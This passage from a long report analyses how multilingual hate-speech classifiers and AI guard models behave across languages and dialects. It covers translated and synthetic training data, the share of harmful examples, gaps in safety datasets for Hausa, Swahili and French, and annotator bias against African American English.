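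On these tests, extra Spanish, Portuguese and Italian labels helped mainly the classifiers that had no English training. Extra Hindi and Arabic labels made the best classifier worse on these tests. Its score fell from 62 with 10 Hindi examples to 33 with 2,000, and from 67 to 31 in Arabic. A classifier that labels every case harmless would score 23, and the classifiers without English training almost always scored at or near that level. Over the same range, the best classifier's scores on held-out tweets rose from 52 to 60 in Hindi and from 54 to 70 in Arabic, so a developer who ran only the usual held-out test would have seen steady improvement.

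Röttger and colleagues blame narrow training data. The Hindi dataset contains tweets found through trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic dataset contains tweets found with keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. A classifier trained on such tweets may learn to associate hate with those topics and miss hate against women or disabled people.

Another explanation is that the classifiers learned how rare hate was in their training data. These two collections had the lowest hateful shares of the five. Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated to its training set and it flags posts that score at least 50%. If 41.5% of the training posts are hateful, as in the Spanish collection, it flags a post when the wording is at least 1.4 times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. If 12.3% are hateful, as in the Hindi collection, the wording must be at least 7.1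 times as common. On a test where 70% of cases are hateful, a classifier with that stricter standard would miss a great many of them.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the collections with the least hate are also the ones the researchers describe as narrow. One comparison, however, counts against prevalence being the only cause. A classifier was first trained on English posts, 22.0% of which were hateful, almost the same share as in the Arabic collection. Its score on the Arabic cases still fell from 51 to 26 as Arabic labels were added.

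Even this isn't decisive, because the classifier may have started out flagging too much Arabic. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese wrongly flagged 60% of positive statements about protected groups in Hindi and 52% in Arabic, compared with 19% in Italian. If the English-trained classifier also flagged too much, adding Arabic labels could have lowered the share it flagged towards the share labelled hateful in its training data. Script and dialect may matter too. The Hindi test cases are in Latin script and the Arabic ones are in the Egyptian dialect, so training on tweets in another script or dialect might not help much with them.

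A fairly easy experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could retrain on the Hindi collection after removing enough harmless tweets to raise the hateful share to 40%, and on the Spanish collection with the hateful share cut to 12%. They could also report the AUC, which would stay the same if the scores dropped uniformly.

In *SEAHateCheck*, the closest thing to a follow-up, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine open language models on up to 5,000 labelled posts per dataset and tested them on similar cases in eight languages or varieties of Southeast Asia. In Indonesian, where 29% of the training posts were hateful, six of the nine models got worse, and the researchers suspect that the uneven labels were the cause. But in Mandarin, where the labels were evenly split, seven of the nine got worse, and the best of them, Gemma, dropped from 77 to 65. The researchers attribute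 the Mandarin results to disguised spellings, which the tests include and the training posts may lack.

The Vietnamese results give some support to rebalancing. Only 11% of the full Vietnamese collection was hateful, a smaller share than in the Hindi collection, but Ng and colleagues sampled it down to an even split, and all nine models improved. The Mandarin result suggests that an even split does not make up for training posts that don't resemble the ones the classifier will be used on.

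### What happens to each error rate

F1 makes all of this harder to interpret because it combines the two kinds of error. On a test set of 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts, a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% has a macro F1 of 74, as does one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%. The first misses 200 hateful posts and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, and these counts are reversed for the second.

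Large language models that haven't been trained on labelled examples in a language tend to miss much of its toxic content. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), 94% of the comments GPT-4.1 flagged were toxic, but it caught only 58% of the toxic comments. With context added to the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 79% but also flagged 21% of harmless comments.

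Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, give enough detail to compute both rates before and after local training. They worked with civil society groups to collect posts in Swahili, Levantine Arabic and African French, which native speakers labelled for abuse directed at women and gender minorities. The next table compares OpenAI's larger open guard model, without fine-tuning, with smaller models they fine-tuned on roughly 470 to 720 of these posts per language plus some existing public data.

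| Language | Guard model: TPR | FPR | Trained on one language: TPR | FPR | Trained on all three: TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 39% | 8% | 78% | 32% | 82% | 37% |
| Levantine Arabic | 62% | 6% | 80% | 12% | 84% | 30% |
| African French | 68% | 32% | 79% | 28% | 88% | 50% |

With single-language training, the gap in true positive rate between the best and worst languages shrank from 29 points to less than 2, so a few hundred local labels per language can apparently bring detection rates much closer together. But the false positive rate in Swahili quadrupled, and it was highest for harmless posts about women or gender, which is a serious fault in a classifier meant to protect women. The guard model wrongly flagged 19% of those Swahili posts, and the fine-tuned model flagged 66%.

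The Swahili model was better than the guard model at telling abuse from harmless posts, with a balanced accuracy of 73% compared with 66%. But much of the rise in its true positive rate came with a greater tendency to flag posts. French was the only language in which single-language training reduced both missed abuse and false alarms.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the guard model is a different model from the fine-tuned ones. The researchers also chose posts by keyword and then by how unsure a model was about them, so about 38% of the Swahili training posts were abusive. A classifier trained on that mix may flag too many posts on a platform where abuse is rare, the opposite of what may have happened in Hindi.

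### Whether large language models have moved the curve

Large language models perform much better without any examples than the classifiers of 2022, which needed dozens before they were useful. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in fifteen African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. GPT-4o averaged a macro F1 of 63 with no examples, 69 with five in the prompt and 72 with twenty. An open model, Gemma 2 27B, went from 37 to 57 with the first five examples and gained less than 2 points from the next fifteen. As with the earlier classifiers, the gains shrank as examples were added, but this happened within far fewer examples. Some of the gain from the first five probably came from the model learning what the three labels mean, rather than anything about the language.

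Training on thousands of labels still gave a better average result than prompting with twenty. The researchers also fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model with pretraining in African languages, on all fifteen training sets together. It averaged 74, compared with 68 for GPT-4o with twenty examples, in a comparison based on one training run and one prompt. GPT-4o scored higher only in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yoruba.

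Fine-tuning can produce a poor classifier, as it did for Yoruba. Only 150 of the dataset's 4,879 Yoruba tweets are hateful. When Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Yoruba data alone, its F1 for hateful tweets was 7 out of 100, compared with 53 for GPT-4o. The shortage of hateful tweets can't be the whole explanation, because the same method scored 69 for Zulu, which had only 147.

Labelled examples also improved detection in studies of Urdu. For Urdu in Latin letters, *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 56 without examples and more than 93 after fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), reports that putting a few examples in the prompt raised the F1 of the language model Mistral-7B from 56 to 67.

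*MUTEX* (2026) tested the effect of adding examples on a harder task, marking which words in an Urdu text are toxic. A multilingual model scored 53.5 with 2,868 training examples. Increasing these to 5,737 brought only a small gain, but going from 5,737 to 8,605 brought the biggest, 3.3 points, which a developer who stopped after the first increase would have missed. The last 2,868 of the 14,342 examples added only 0.7 points.

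Most of these results favour fine-tuning, but they come from tests drawn from the same collection as the training data. Bokaei and colleagues also found that, on tests of this kind, fine-tuned models beat GPT-4o without examples in all fourteen languages they studied. On the independent cases from Ng and colleagues, however, OpenAI's o3, with no fine-tuning, outscored the best fine-tuned open model in five of the eight languages or varieties, by 17 points in Mandarin and very narrowly in Tagalog. The fine-tuned models were ahead in Thai, Vietnamese and Singlish.

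From labelled examples, a model seems to learn both how people express hate in a language and how one set of annotators decided what counted as hate in one collection of posts. Both improve its score on a held-out test, but only the first helps much on new kinds of posts, and a strong language model may already have learned much of it. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and o3, so performance before any labels are added has probably risen further. It is unclear whether a few thousand labels would still improve the newest models.

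### When the labels come from other languages

Platforms often train one classifier for many languages, so adding labels in one language may affect how well it works in the others. Bokaei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the open model LLaMA-3-8B on each language alone, on all fourteen together, on equal samples of 2,000 posts per language, and on groups of languages that had transferred well to each other. The table shows macro F1 for six of the languages.

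| Language | Own data only | All data pooled | Equal samples pooled | Group of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

Pooling the training data from all the languages improved results in the European languages but lowered them by 12 to 16 points in Hindi, Persian, Bengali and Malay. Two versions of Gemma showed the same pattern, with losses of 9 to 14 points. The volume of English data alone doesn't seem to explain the losses, because the researchers had capped the larger training sets at about 9,000 posts, and Bengali had as many as English. Training on equal samples from each language recovered most of the loss in Hindi but little of it in the other three.

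Choosing which languages to train on together worked better. A model trained only on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, as high as one trained on Hindi, while one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic. Across all pairs, similarity between the languages predicted transfer moderately well (a correlation of 0.46), and differences in dataset size hardly mattered. Detection of explicit slurs and threats transferred even between distant languages, but detection of sarcasm often didn't. For example, the Urdu model missed sarcastic hate in Bengali that the Bengali model caught. The gains from grouping are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the groups after seeing which languages did well on these same tests.

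When Muhammad and colleagues trained AfroXLMR-76L on all fifteen languages in the African data together instead of one at a time, scores rose in twelve of them, by one to two points on average. Languages with few hateful examples gained the most. In single runs, the F1 for hateful tweets rose from 27 to 56 in Algerian Arabic and from 69 to 80 in Zulu, but fell from 80 to 73 in Hausa.

The difference is likely because one project labelled all the African tweets with the same three categories, whereas Bokaei and colleagues had to merge datasets from many teams that defined hate differently. A model trained on the pooled data therefore learns from contradictory labels, and it may be less accurate in languages whose annotators used a different definition from the majority.

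Pooling languages can also change how readily a classifier flags posts. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained on all three languages had a higher TPR and a higher FPR in each language than the single-language models. In French, it wrongly flagged 50% of harmless posts, compared with 28% for the French-only model. The extra languages may not be the cause, because the pooled model was also a different model from the single-language ones and larger than most of them. A platform that adds Swahili labels to a shared classifier should still recheck both error rates in French.

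## Translated and synthetic training data in multilingual guard models

Developers of guard models can rarely find labelled examples of dangerous chatbot requests originally written in a language such as Hausa, so they usually make their own. They machine-translate English examples, or have a language model write new ones and then translate those. This gives the guard model more Hausa training examples but no more information about any individual prompt. The developers also choose what share of the examples is harmful, regardless of the share among real Hausa prompts.

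### From an English prompt to a Hausa training example

*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Astroware AI, which makes the HaloGuard guard model, wrote the report and ran its tests.

Astroware began with a written safety policy in English that divides harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories. A language model then wrote prompts for each. For every harmful subcategory, it also wrote harmless prompts with similar topics and vocabulary, such as a question about investigating arson to match one about committing it. This should stop the guard from relying on alarming words. Local targets are also lost when the prompts are written, because translators will not add a slur used only in northern Nigeria to the Hausa data if nobody thought to include it in the original prompts.

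Each translation then keeps the label of its English original. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) labelled their translations this way in *PolyGuard* and had speakers of 16 languages check 50 items per language. The majority verdict on whether an item was harmful almost always stayed the same after translation, with an agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the raters often disagreed with one another about which items were harmful (0.46), so doubtful English labels are carried into every language. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with English tests and decided that the test label was wrong in just over half, including one where "Tell me a joke about men" was labelled harmful. That share is probably too high, because Astroware judged the cases by its own policy.

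According to Astroware, language models by default translate terse or slangy requests into polished, formal sentences. The company had its translation model identify the tone of each prompt before translating it, and instructed it to keep that tone. The models also refuse to translate some harmful prompts. A Swahili refusal once entered the data labelled as a harmless prompt because the filter checked only for English refusals. Another model got stuck repeating itself in more than a quarter of its Yoruba output.

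A second model then checks whether each harmful translation still makes the same request, and rejects those that soften it. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. Astroware switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba but kept the filters for refusals and loops. Translations into these three languages are therefore checked less than the others, although they are especially likely to contain errors.

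### An invented difference in prevalence

Astroware trained an early version of HaloGuard on translations of the harmful prompts only. That version rated harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, such as a Chinese remark about nice weather, as almost certainly harmful.

The developers had in effect told the guard that prevalence in Chinese was 100%. A well-fitted classifier weighs a prompt's wording against prevalence, which it learns from the mix of examples in its training data:

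odds of harm = (harmful ÷ harmless examples in the language) × (frequency of the wording in harmful ÷ in harmless examples)

Suppose the wording of a prompt is three times as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones. If the training data has nine harmful examples for each harmless one, the odds that the prompt is harmful are 9 × 1/3 = 3, or a 75% chance. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the chance is 25%. On a platform where 1% of prompts are harmful, the true chance is 0.3%. When a language has no harmless examples, the ratio of harmful to harmless examples is infinite, and no wording, however innocent, can lower the score.

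An artificial difference between languages in the share of harmful training examples moves the true and false positive rates in the same direction, as a real difference in prevalence would. Developers create this difference through their choice of examples, so they can remove it. Astroware removed it by translating each harmful prompt and its harmless partner into 46 languages. The resulting even split still overstates how common harm is in real traffic, but it does so equally in every language.

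Too many harmless examples cause the opposite problem. When harmless translations grew to 66% of the data in one uncontrolled build, the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English. Alibaba's Qwen team noticed a similar effect while building its own guard model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the proportion of safe examples from an even split made the model pass borderline prompts it had previously flagged. (A later passage in the same report describes the effect the other way round, so this is weaker support than it looks.)

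Astroware describes HaloGuard's final mix as roughly one to one, but harmful prompts make up 45% of the English examples and between 25% and 36% in the other language groups. By itself, this remaining difference should make the guard slightly more lenient outside English.

### Wrongful flags in Hindi and Thai

Astroware's test used PolyGuardPrompts, which has the same prompts in all 17 of its languages, so differences in the share of harmful prompts can't explain any gap between languages. The company published the results by language group. Hindi is the only Indic language in the test and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, and the published averages are consistent with exactly these 17 languages, so the Indic and Southeast Asian results can be read as results for Hindi and Thai.

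| Language | Smaller model: TPR | FPR | Larger model: TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% |
| Ten other European languages | 99.0% | 16.2% | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 98.6% | 22.5% | 98.1% | 17.6% |
| Arabic | 98.0% | 22.9% | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Hindi | 94.2% | 68.5% | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Thai | 91.3% | 62.7% | 88.0% | 52.6% |

Astroware concludes that the guard flags too many harmless prompts in every language group outside English, but it compares their false positive rates with an English rate of 4.3% averaged over seven other tests. On the same prompts, the smaller model's false positive rate in English is 22.1%, about the same as in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. The remedy therefore seems to have worked for those four languages, none of which uses the Latin alphabet. The large gaps are in Hindi and Thai, where the smaller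 model wrongly flags about two in three harmless prompts.

It also misses more harmful prompts in those two languages, so it is worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and changing the cutoff would only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. The larger model has about five times as many parameters, and the main difference in Hindi and Thai is that it flags fewer prompts of both kinds.

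Astroware attributes the weaker results for Indic and Southeast Asian languages to a lack of data, saying that these groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples, but its own breakdown contradicts this. Harmful prompts make up 29% of the Indic examples and 30% of the Southeast Asian ones, but only 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which do far better. The total number of examples doesn't explain the gap either, since the published shares work out to an average of about 16,000 training examples per language in both the Indic and the European group.

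One possible cause is the underlying language model. Astroware built HaloGuard on Qwen3.5, a relative of the Qwen3.8 model that did so poorly in Tamil in the tests by Du and colleagues. Poor translations are another possibility, though the same model translated the Hindi and Chinese data, and another translated both the Thai and the European-language data. Training a different base model on the same data would help separate these explanations.

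PolyGuardPrompts contains no African languages. HaloGuard trained on seven of them, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, and its error rates there are unknown.

### Training on 13 languages and testing on 11 others

If labels carry over well between languages, a developer might not need to translate training data into every language. Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested this in *CREST* with a small guard model from their company, Repello AI. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on ordinary text in 100 languages. They grouped those languages into eight clusters by how similarly XLM-R represents them, then chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, for a total of 13 training languages. The labelled data were 30,000 English examples and their machine translations into the other twelve languages.

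Bansal and Mishra then tested the model in 11 low-resource languages for which it had no labels in its training data, using machine translations of six English tests. They report F1 for each test. Three of the tests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The other three also contain harmless material. The last two columns of the table show the average of the published scores for each kind of test.

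| Language | All six tests | Harmful requests only | Harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 91.2 | 81.4 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 90.0 | 82.7 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 89.4 | 82.8 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 89.9 | 81.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 88.6 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 90.3 | 79.1 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 87.6 | 80.5 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 87.4 | 80.5 |
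| Hausa | 83.9 | 89.2 | 78.6 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 87.0 | 78.3 |

Every language scores within 4 points of English overall, but the results differ by type of test. Six of the eleven languages beat English when every request is harmful, and all eleven fall behind it when harmless material is mixed in. We would expect this pattern if the model flagged both harmful and harmless material more often in these languages, as HaloGuard does in Thai. On JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that flagged everything would score 67. This model scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai. Bansal and Mishra don't report false positive rates, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

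They also measured how much a language's own examples help. In Assamese, a model trained only on Assamese translations scored 84.7, and one trained only on Hindi translations scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one, 86.1 against 85.6. Even Chinese was a fairly good substitute, as a model trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7 over six Indic languages, compared with 86.3 for the Hindi-trained model.

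A developer who already has Hindi data would therefore gain almost nothing from translating it into Sindhi. This fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that a group's own examples matter little when the model already represents that group much like the others. The result is weaker evidence about the value of data written by Sindhi speakers. The Sindhi and Hindi training sets were translations of the same English prompts, so neither the Sindhi set nor the tests contained threats, insults or targets that the Hindi set lacked. The result also does not cover languages outside XLM-R's 100, for which the model would have no pretraining text to build on.

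Scores are more mixed on material that didn't start out as English prompts. On IndicSafe, a test with local safety labels in Indian languages, the larger CREST model scored 82. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which also reflects local norms, it scored 57, behind the smaller CREST model at 69 and the larger PolyGuard model at 76. Bansal and Mishra themselves cite this weak result as a sign of what machine translation leaves out.

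### Real conversations compared with translations

PolyGuard offers the best evidence on this question because Kumar and colleagues trained each base model on machine-translated examples alone, on real conversations between people and chatbots alone, and on both. Their full training set has 1.47 million translated examples and 0.43 million real conversations, in 17 languages.

| Base model | Training data | F1 on PolyGuardPrompts | F1 on other multilingual tests | TPR on a third group of tests |
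|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| | Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| | Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Translations | 82.2 | 70.0 | 74.8% |
| | Real conversations | 59.4 | 65.1 | 72.2% |
| | Both | 80.1 | 70.4 | 78.8% |

The larger model performed as well on tests from other sources when trained on real conversations as when trained on translations, even though there were fewer than a third as many real examples. On PolyGuardPrompts, it scored 20 points lower when trained on the real conversations. That test comes from the same English dataset as the translated training examples, so a developer who used it alone would badly underrate the real conversations.

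Subject matter may explain this as much as translation does. Non-violent crime and hate are the most common harms in the translated set, while sexual content dominates in the real conversations. The third group of tests contains only harmful texts, so some of the larger model's gain there could come from flagging more texts overall. The small model did worse in every group of tests when trained on the real conversations, perhaps because it needed the translated set's extra examples. Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation once. Their recommendation to use both kinds of data is sensible, though for the larger model, adding real conversations to the translations changed no score by more than 2 points.

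Kumar and colleagues found that removing the worst translations from the training data didn't reliably help. Of the two larger models they tested, one improved and the other got worse. They suspect that training on clumsy translations prepares a guard model for the clumsy text in some tests.

HaloGuard's larger model now slightly outscores PolyGuard's best on PolyGuardPrompts, with a macro F1 of 88.0 against 87.1. HaloGuard's listed source material includes 49,550 records from WildGuard, the collection from which Kumar and colleagues made PolyGuardPrompts, although Astroware stresses that its guard shares no English source with the test. Astroware used WildGuard's published training portion as a model of style and a source of hard examples, so HaloGuard should not have seen the test prompts themselves, but it has probably seen prompts in a similar style.

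### Unequal amounts of data in Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard's developers say it supports 119 languages and dialects, but 94% of its 1.19 million training examples are in 13 languages. Other Qwen models wrote many of the examples, labelled them by vote and translated them into 15 languages. The developers published each language's share of the training data and the scores on RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts that native speakers adapted to their languages. The table gives F1 for the largest version, first counting "Controversial" verdicts as harmful and then counting only "Unsafe" ones.

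| Language | Share of training data | F1, "Controversial" counts | F1, only "Unsafe" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| English | 21.9% | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Russian | 5.4% | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| French | 3.0% | 90.8 | 68.9 |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 88.9 | 77.4 |
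| Italian | 2.7% | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| Average of 30 others | | 83.9 | 43.9 |

Among the named languages, a larger share of the data doesn't go with a higher score. Korean has more than three times as much data as French and does worse. Indonesian has twice as much as Spanish and does much worse, though PolyGuard also got its lowest score in Indonesian, so those test items may be hard. The 30 other languages lag behind English by 8 points when "Controversial" counts as unsafe and by 31 points when it doesn't. Part of the larger gap must come from harmful prompts that the model labels "Controversial" rather than unsafe. However, counting that label as unsafe also made the smallest version of the model flag most of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the test by Sabadin and colleagues, and F1 only partly reflects such errors.

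On PolyGuard's machine-translated test of chatbot answers, the same model scored 78.4 in English and averaged 77.0 in the languages that the developers didn't list separately. That gap is 1.4 points, compared with 8 points on text adapted by native speakers. The comparison is loose because the tasks and languages differ, but it agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models do better on machine translations than on human ones.

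*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares a newer guard model with Qwen3Guard. The newer model's smallest version averaged 83.6 across languages, a point above Qwen3Guard's smallest at the better of its two cutoffs. The largest Qwen3Guard scored much higher when only "Unsafe" labels counted as harmful than at the other cutoff (87.1 against 78.9). The reverse was true on RTP-LX, so a cutoff tuned on one test would have been a poor choice for the other. The guard models also differ in base model, training data and safety policy, so these comparisons can't show which data closed a gap.

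### What datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French contain

A developer who buys or downloads native data needs to know what it contains. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 21 safety resources, 25 portions in all. For each portion, they compared the public description with the methods section and the released files.

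Descriptions of two resources overstated how much of the text native speakers had written. For the Hausa prompts in TukaBench, native speakers corrected machine translations of English text. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety test for ten African languages, experts wrote only the English questions, and language models produced the rest of the test from them.

UbuntuGuard also allows a direct comparison of Hausa and Swahili, because its developers put both languages through the same steps and scored them on the same automatic measure of translation quality, with a pass mark of 70.

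| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | 66.4 | 93.3 |
| Conversations | 93.3 | 97.0 |

The developers released the Hausa policy documents even though they had failed a check in which one native speaker reviewed 20 samples in each language. Machine translation into Hausa can work, since the conversations passed easily, but the same procedure can produce translations of uneven quality.

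Only 6 of the 25 portions came with a figure for how well annotators agreed on that language's labels. These figures don't track how much data a language has. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement in AfriHate was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. The lowest figure, 0.13, comes from a mostly mixed-language Kenyan dataset in which local fact-checkers graded how extreme a passage was. Onuoha and colleagues blame the grading scheme more than the annotators. Some teams limit repeat labelling to spare annotators from abusive material, which is a good reason, but then nobody can tell how reliable the labels are.

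The gaps in subject matter are more serious. The next table shows the best kind of text Onuoha and colleagues found for each type of harm.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Partly native | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Native |
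| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Swahili has native text on misinformation because researchers collected tweets about a Kenyan election, while French has none. The amount of data in a language therefore doesn't determine which harms the data covers.

Dataset counts and reported sizes can also overstate how much data is available. Four of the Swahili datasets reuse many of the same tweets under different labels, and one of them reports 101,014 items merged from three earlier collections. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 had been released. Another Hausa dataset was advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but none were ever released.

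Onuoha and colleagues had one person rate each portion and didn't measure agreement between their raters, a fault they find in others. They also expect their search missed some datasets. However, their figures for translation quality and release sizes are easy to check, and the missing harms matter for anyone building a guard. People often talk about suicide and sex through hints and euphemisms, and a translated English prompt is unlikely to contain the ones that Hausa speakers use. A developer who wants a guard to recognise them will probably have to pay Hausa speakers to write the examples.

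## Dialects and labels that carry the annotators' errors

Buying more examples from native speakers helps only if they are labeled correctly. When annotators misjudge one dialect more often than others, a classifier trained on their labels learns the mistake, and a test set labeled by the same annotators won't reveal it. The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example from Google's Perspective, which gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

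### Labels for African American English

Tweets aren't labeled with their author's dialect, so Sap and colleagues inferred it from vocabulary. They used a model that other researchers had built from US census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The model estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African American English or in "white-aligned" English.

They applied it to two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. In one, of about 25,000 tweets, the workers chose the label "offensive" more often for tweets that were more likely to be in African American English (a correlation of 0.42). In the other, of about 100,000, the same was true of the label "abusive" (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection.

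| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier: called offensive, among tweets without that label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First classifier: called harmless, among tweets labelled offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| First classifier: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second classifier: called abusive, among tweets without that label | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier, measured against these labels, has a higher TPR and FPR in African American English, as Reich's result predicts for a group with a higher mean. It is also more accurate there, so a developer who compared only accuracy would conclude that it worked better for that dialect. More than three-quarters of the tweets in that collection are labeled "offensive", so a classifier that marks nearly every tweet as offensive will usually match the labels.

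These gaps don't prove that the labels are wrong. The tweets in the first collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, and that search may have brought in an unusually large share of truly offensive tweets in African American English. If such tweets were more common in that dialect within the collection, both rates would be higher even if every label were correct.

Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. Among 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave those in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for those in white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. These differences show bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average,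 which Sap and colleagues assumed.

The most direct evidence about the labels comes from an experiment in which separate groups of crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's inferred dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The first group judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Workers said such a tweet offended them personally in 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of ratings, and of these differences only the drop to 18.0% was statistically significant.

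Annotators' ratings depended on what they knew about the author, which changed about a fifth of the "yes" answers. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrongful flags those ratings would prevent.

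*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. In a 2022 study by Sap and others, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Labels from such annotators would teach a classifier to wrongly flag Black users' posts and to miss abuse aimed at them. English has more data than any other language, so a shortage of data can hardly be the main cause of this bias.

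### What wrong labels do to error rates

An invented example shows how mislabelling changes the error rates. It has 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect. In each set, 60 posts contain a plain attack, and 54 of these are truly harmful. Another 200 contain swearing, and 40 of these are truly harmful. The other 740 are harmless.

The classifier can recognise the three kinds of post but can't tell harmful swearing from harmless swearing. It flags a kind of post if at least half of the training examples of that kind are labelled harmful. The labels in standard English are correct, so it flags only the plain attacks. In the dialect, 160 of the posts with swearing are harmless, but annotators wrongly label some of them harmful. If they mislabel half, 60% of the posts with swearing are labelled harmful, and the classifier flags all 200.

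| | Compared with | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Truth | 57% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Dialect, half of the harmless swearing mislabelled | Labels | 100% | 10% | 67% |
| | Truth | 100% | 18% | 36% |
| Dialect, all of the harmless swearing mislabelled | Labels | 100% | 0.8% | 98% |
| | Truth | 100% | 18% | 36% |

True prevalence is 9.4% in both varieties, but 17.4% or 25.4% of posts in the dialect are labeled harmful. The classifier therefore treats the dialect as a higher-mean group, which raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Targets of harmful posts are better protected in the dialect than in standard English, but the classifier also removes nearly one in five harmless dialect posts.

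The measured gap in false-positive rate (FPR) between the two varieties is smallest when the annotators' errors are most consistent. If they label all the harmless swearing as harmful, the measured FPR is almost the same in both varieties, but the true FPR is still 18% in the dialect. Chen and colleagues' estimates of noise, bias and variance don't reveal the problem either, because they also measure error against the recorded labels.

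More examples make a classifier trained on these labels more likely to flag harmless swearing. If half of the harmless swearing were mislabelled, a classifier trained on only 25 posts with swearing would have about a 15% chance of getting a majority labelled harmless and leaving such posts up. With 2,500 posts, it would practically always flag them. Giving the classifier the thread around each post wouldn't fix this if the annotators had labelled the posts without seeing the thread, since the classifier would still learn to reproduce their judgments.

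### Newer models and reclaimed slurs

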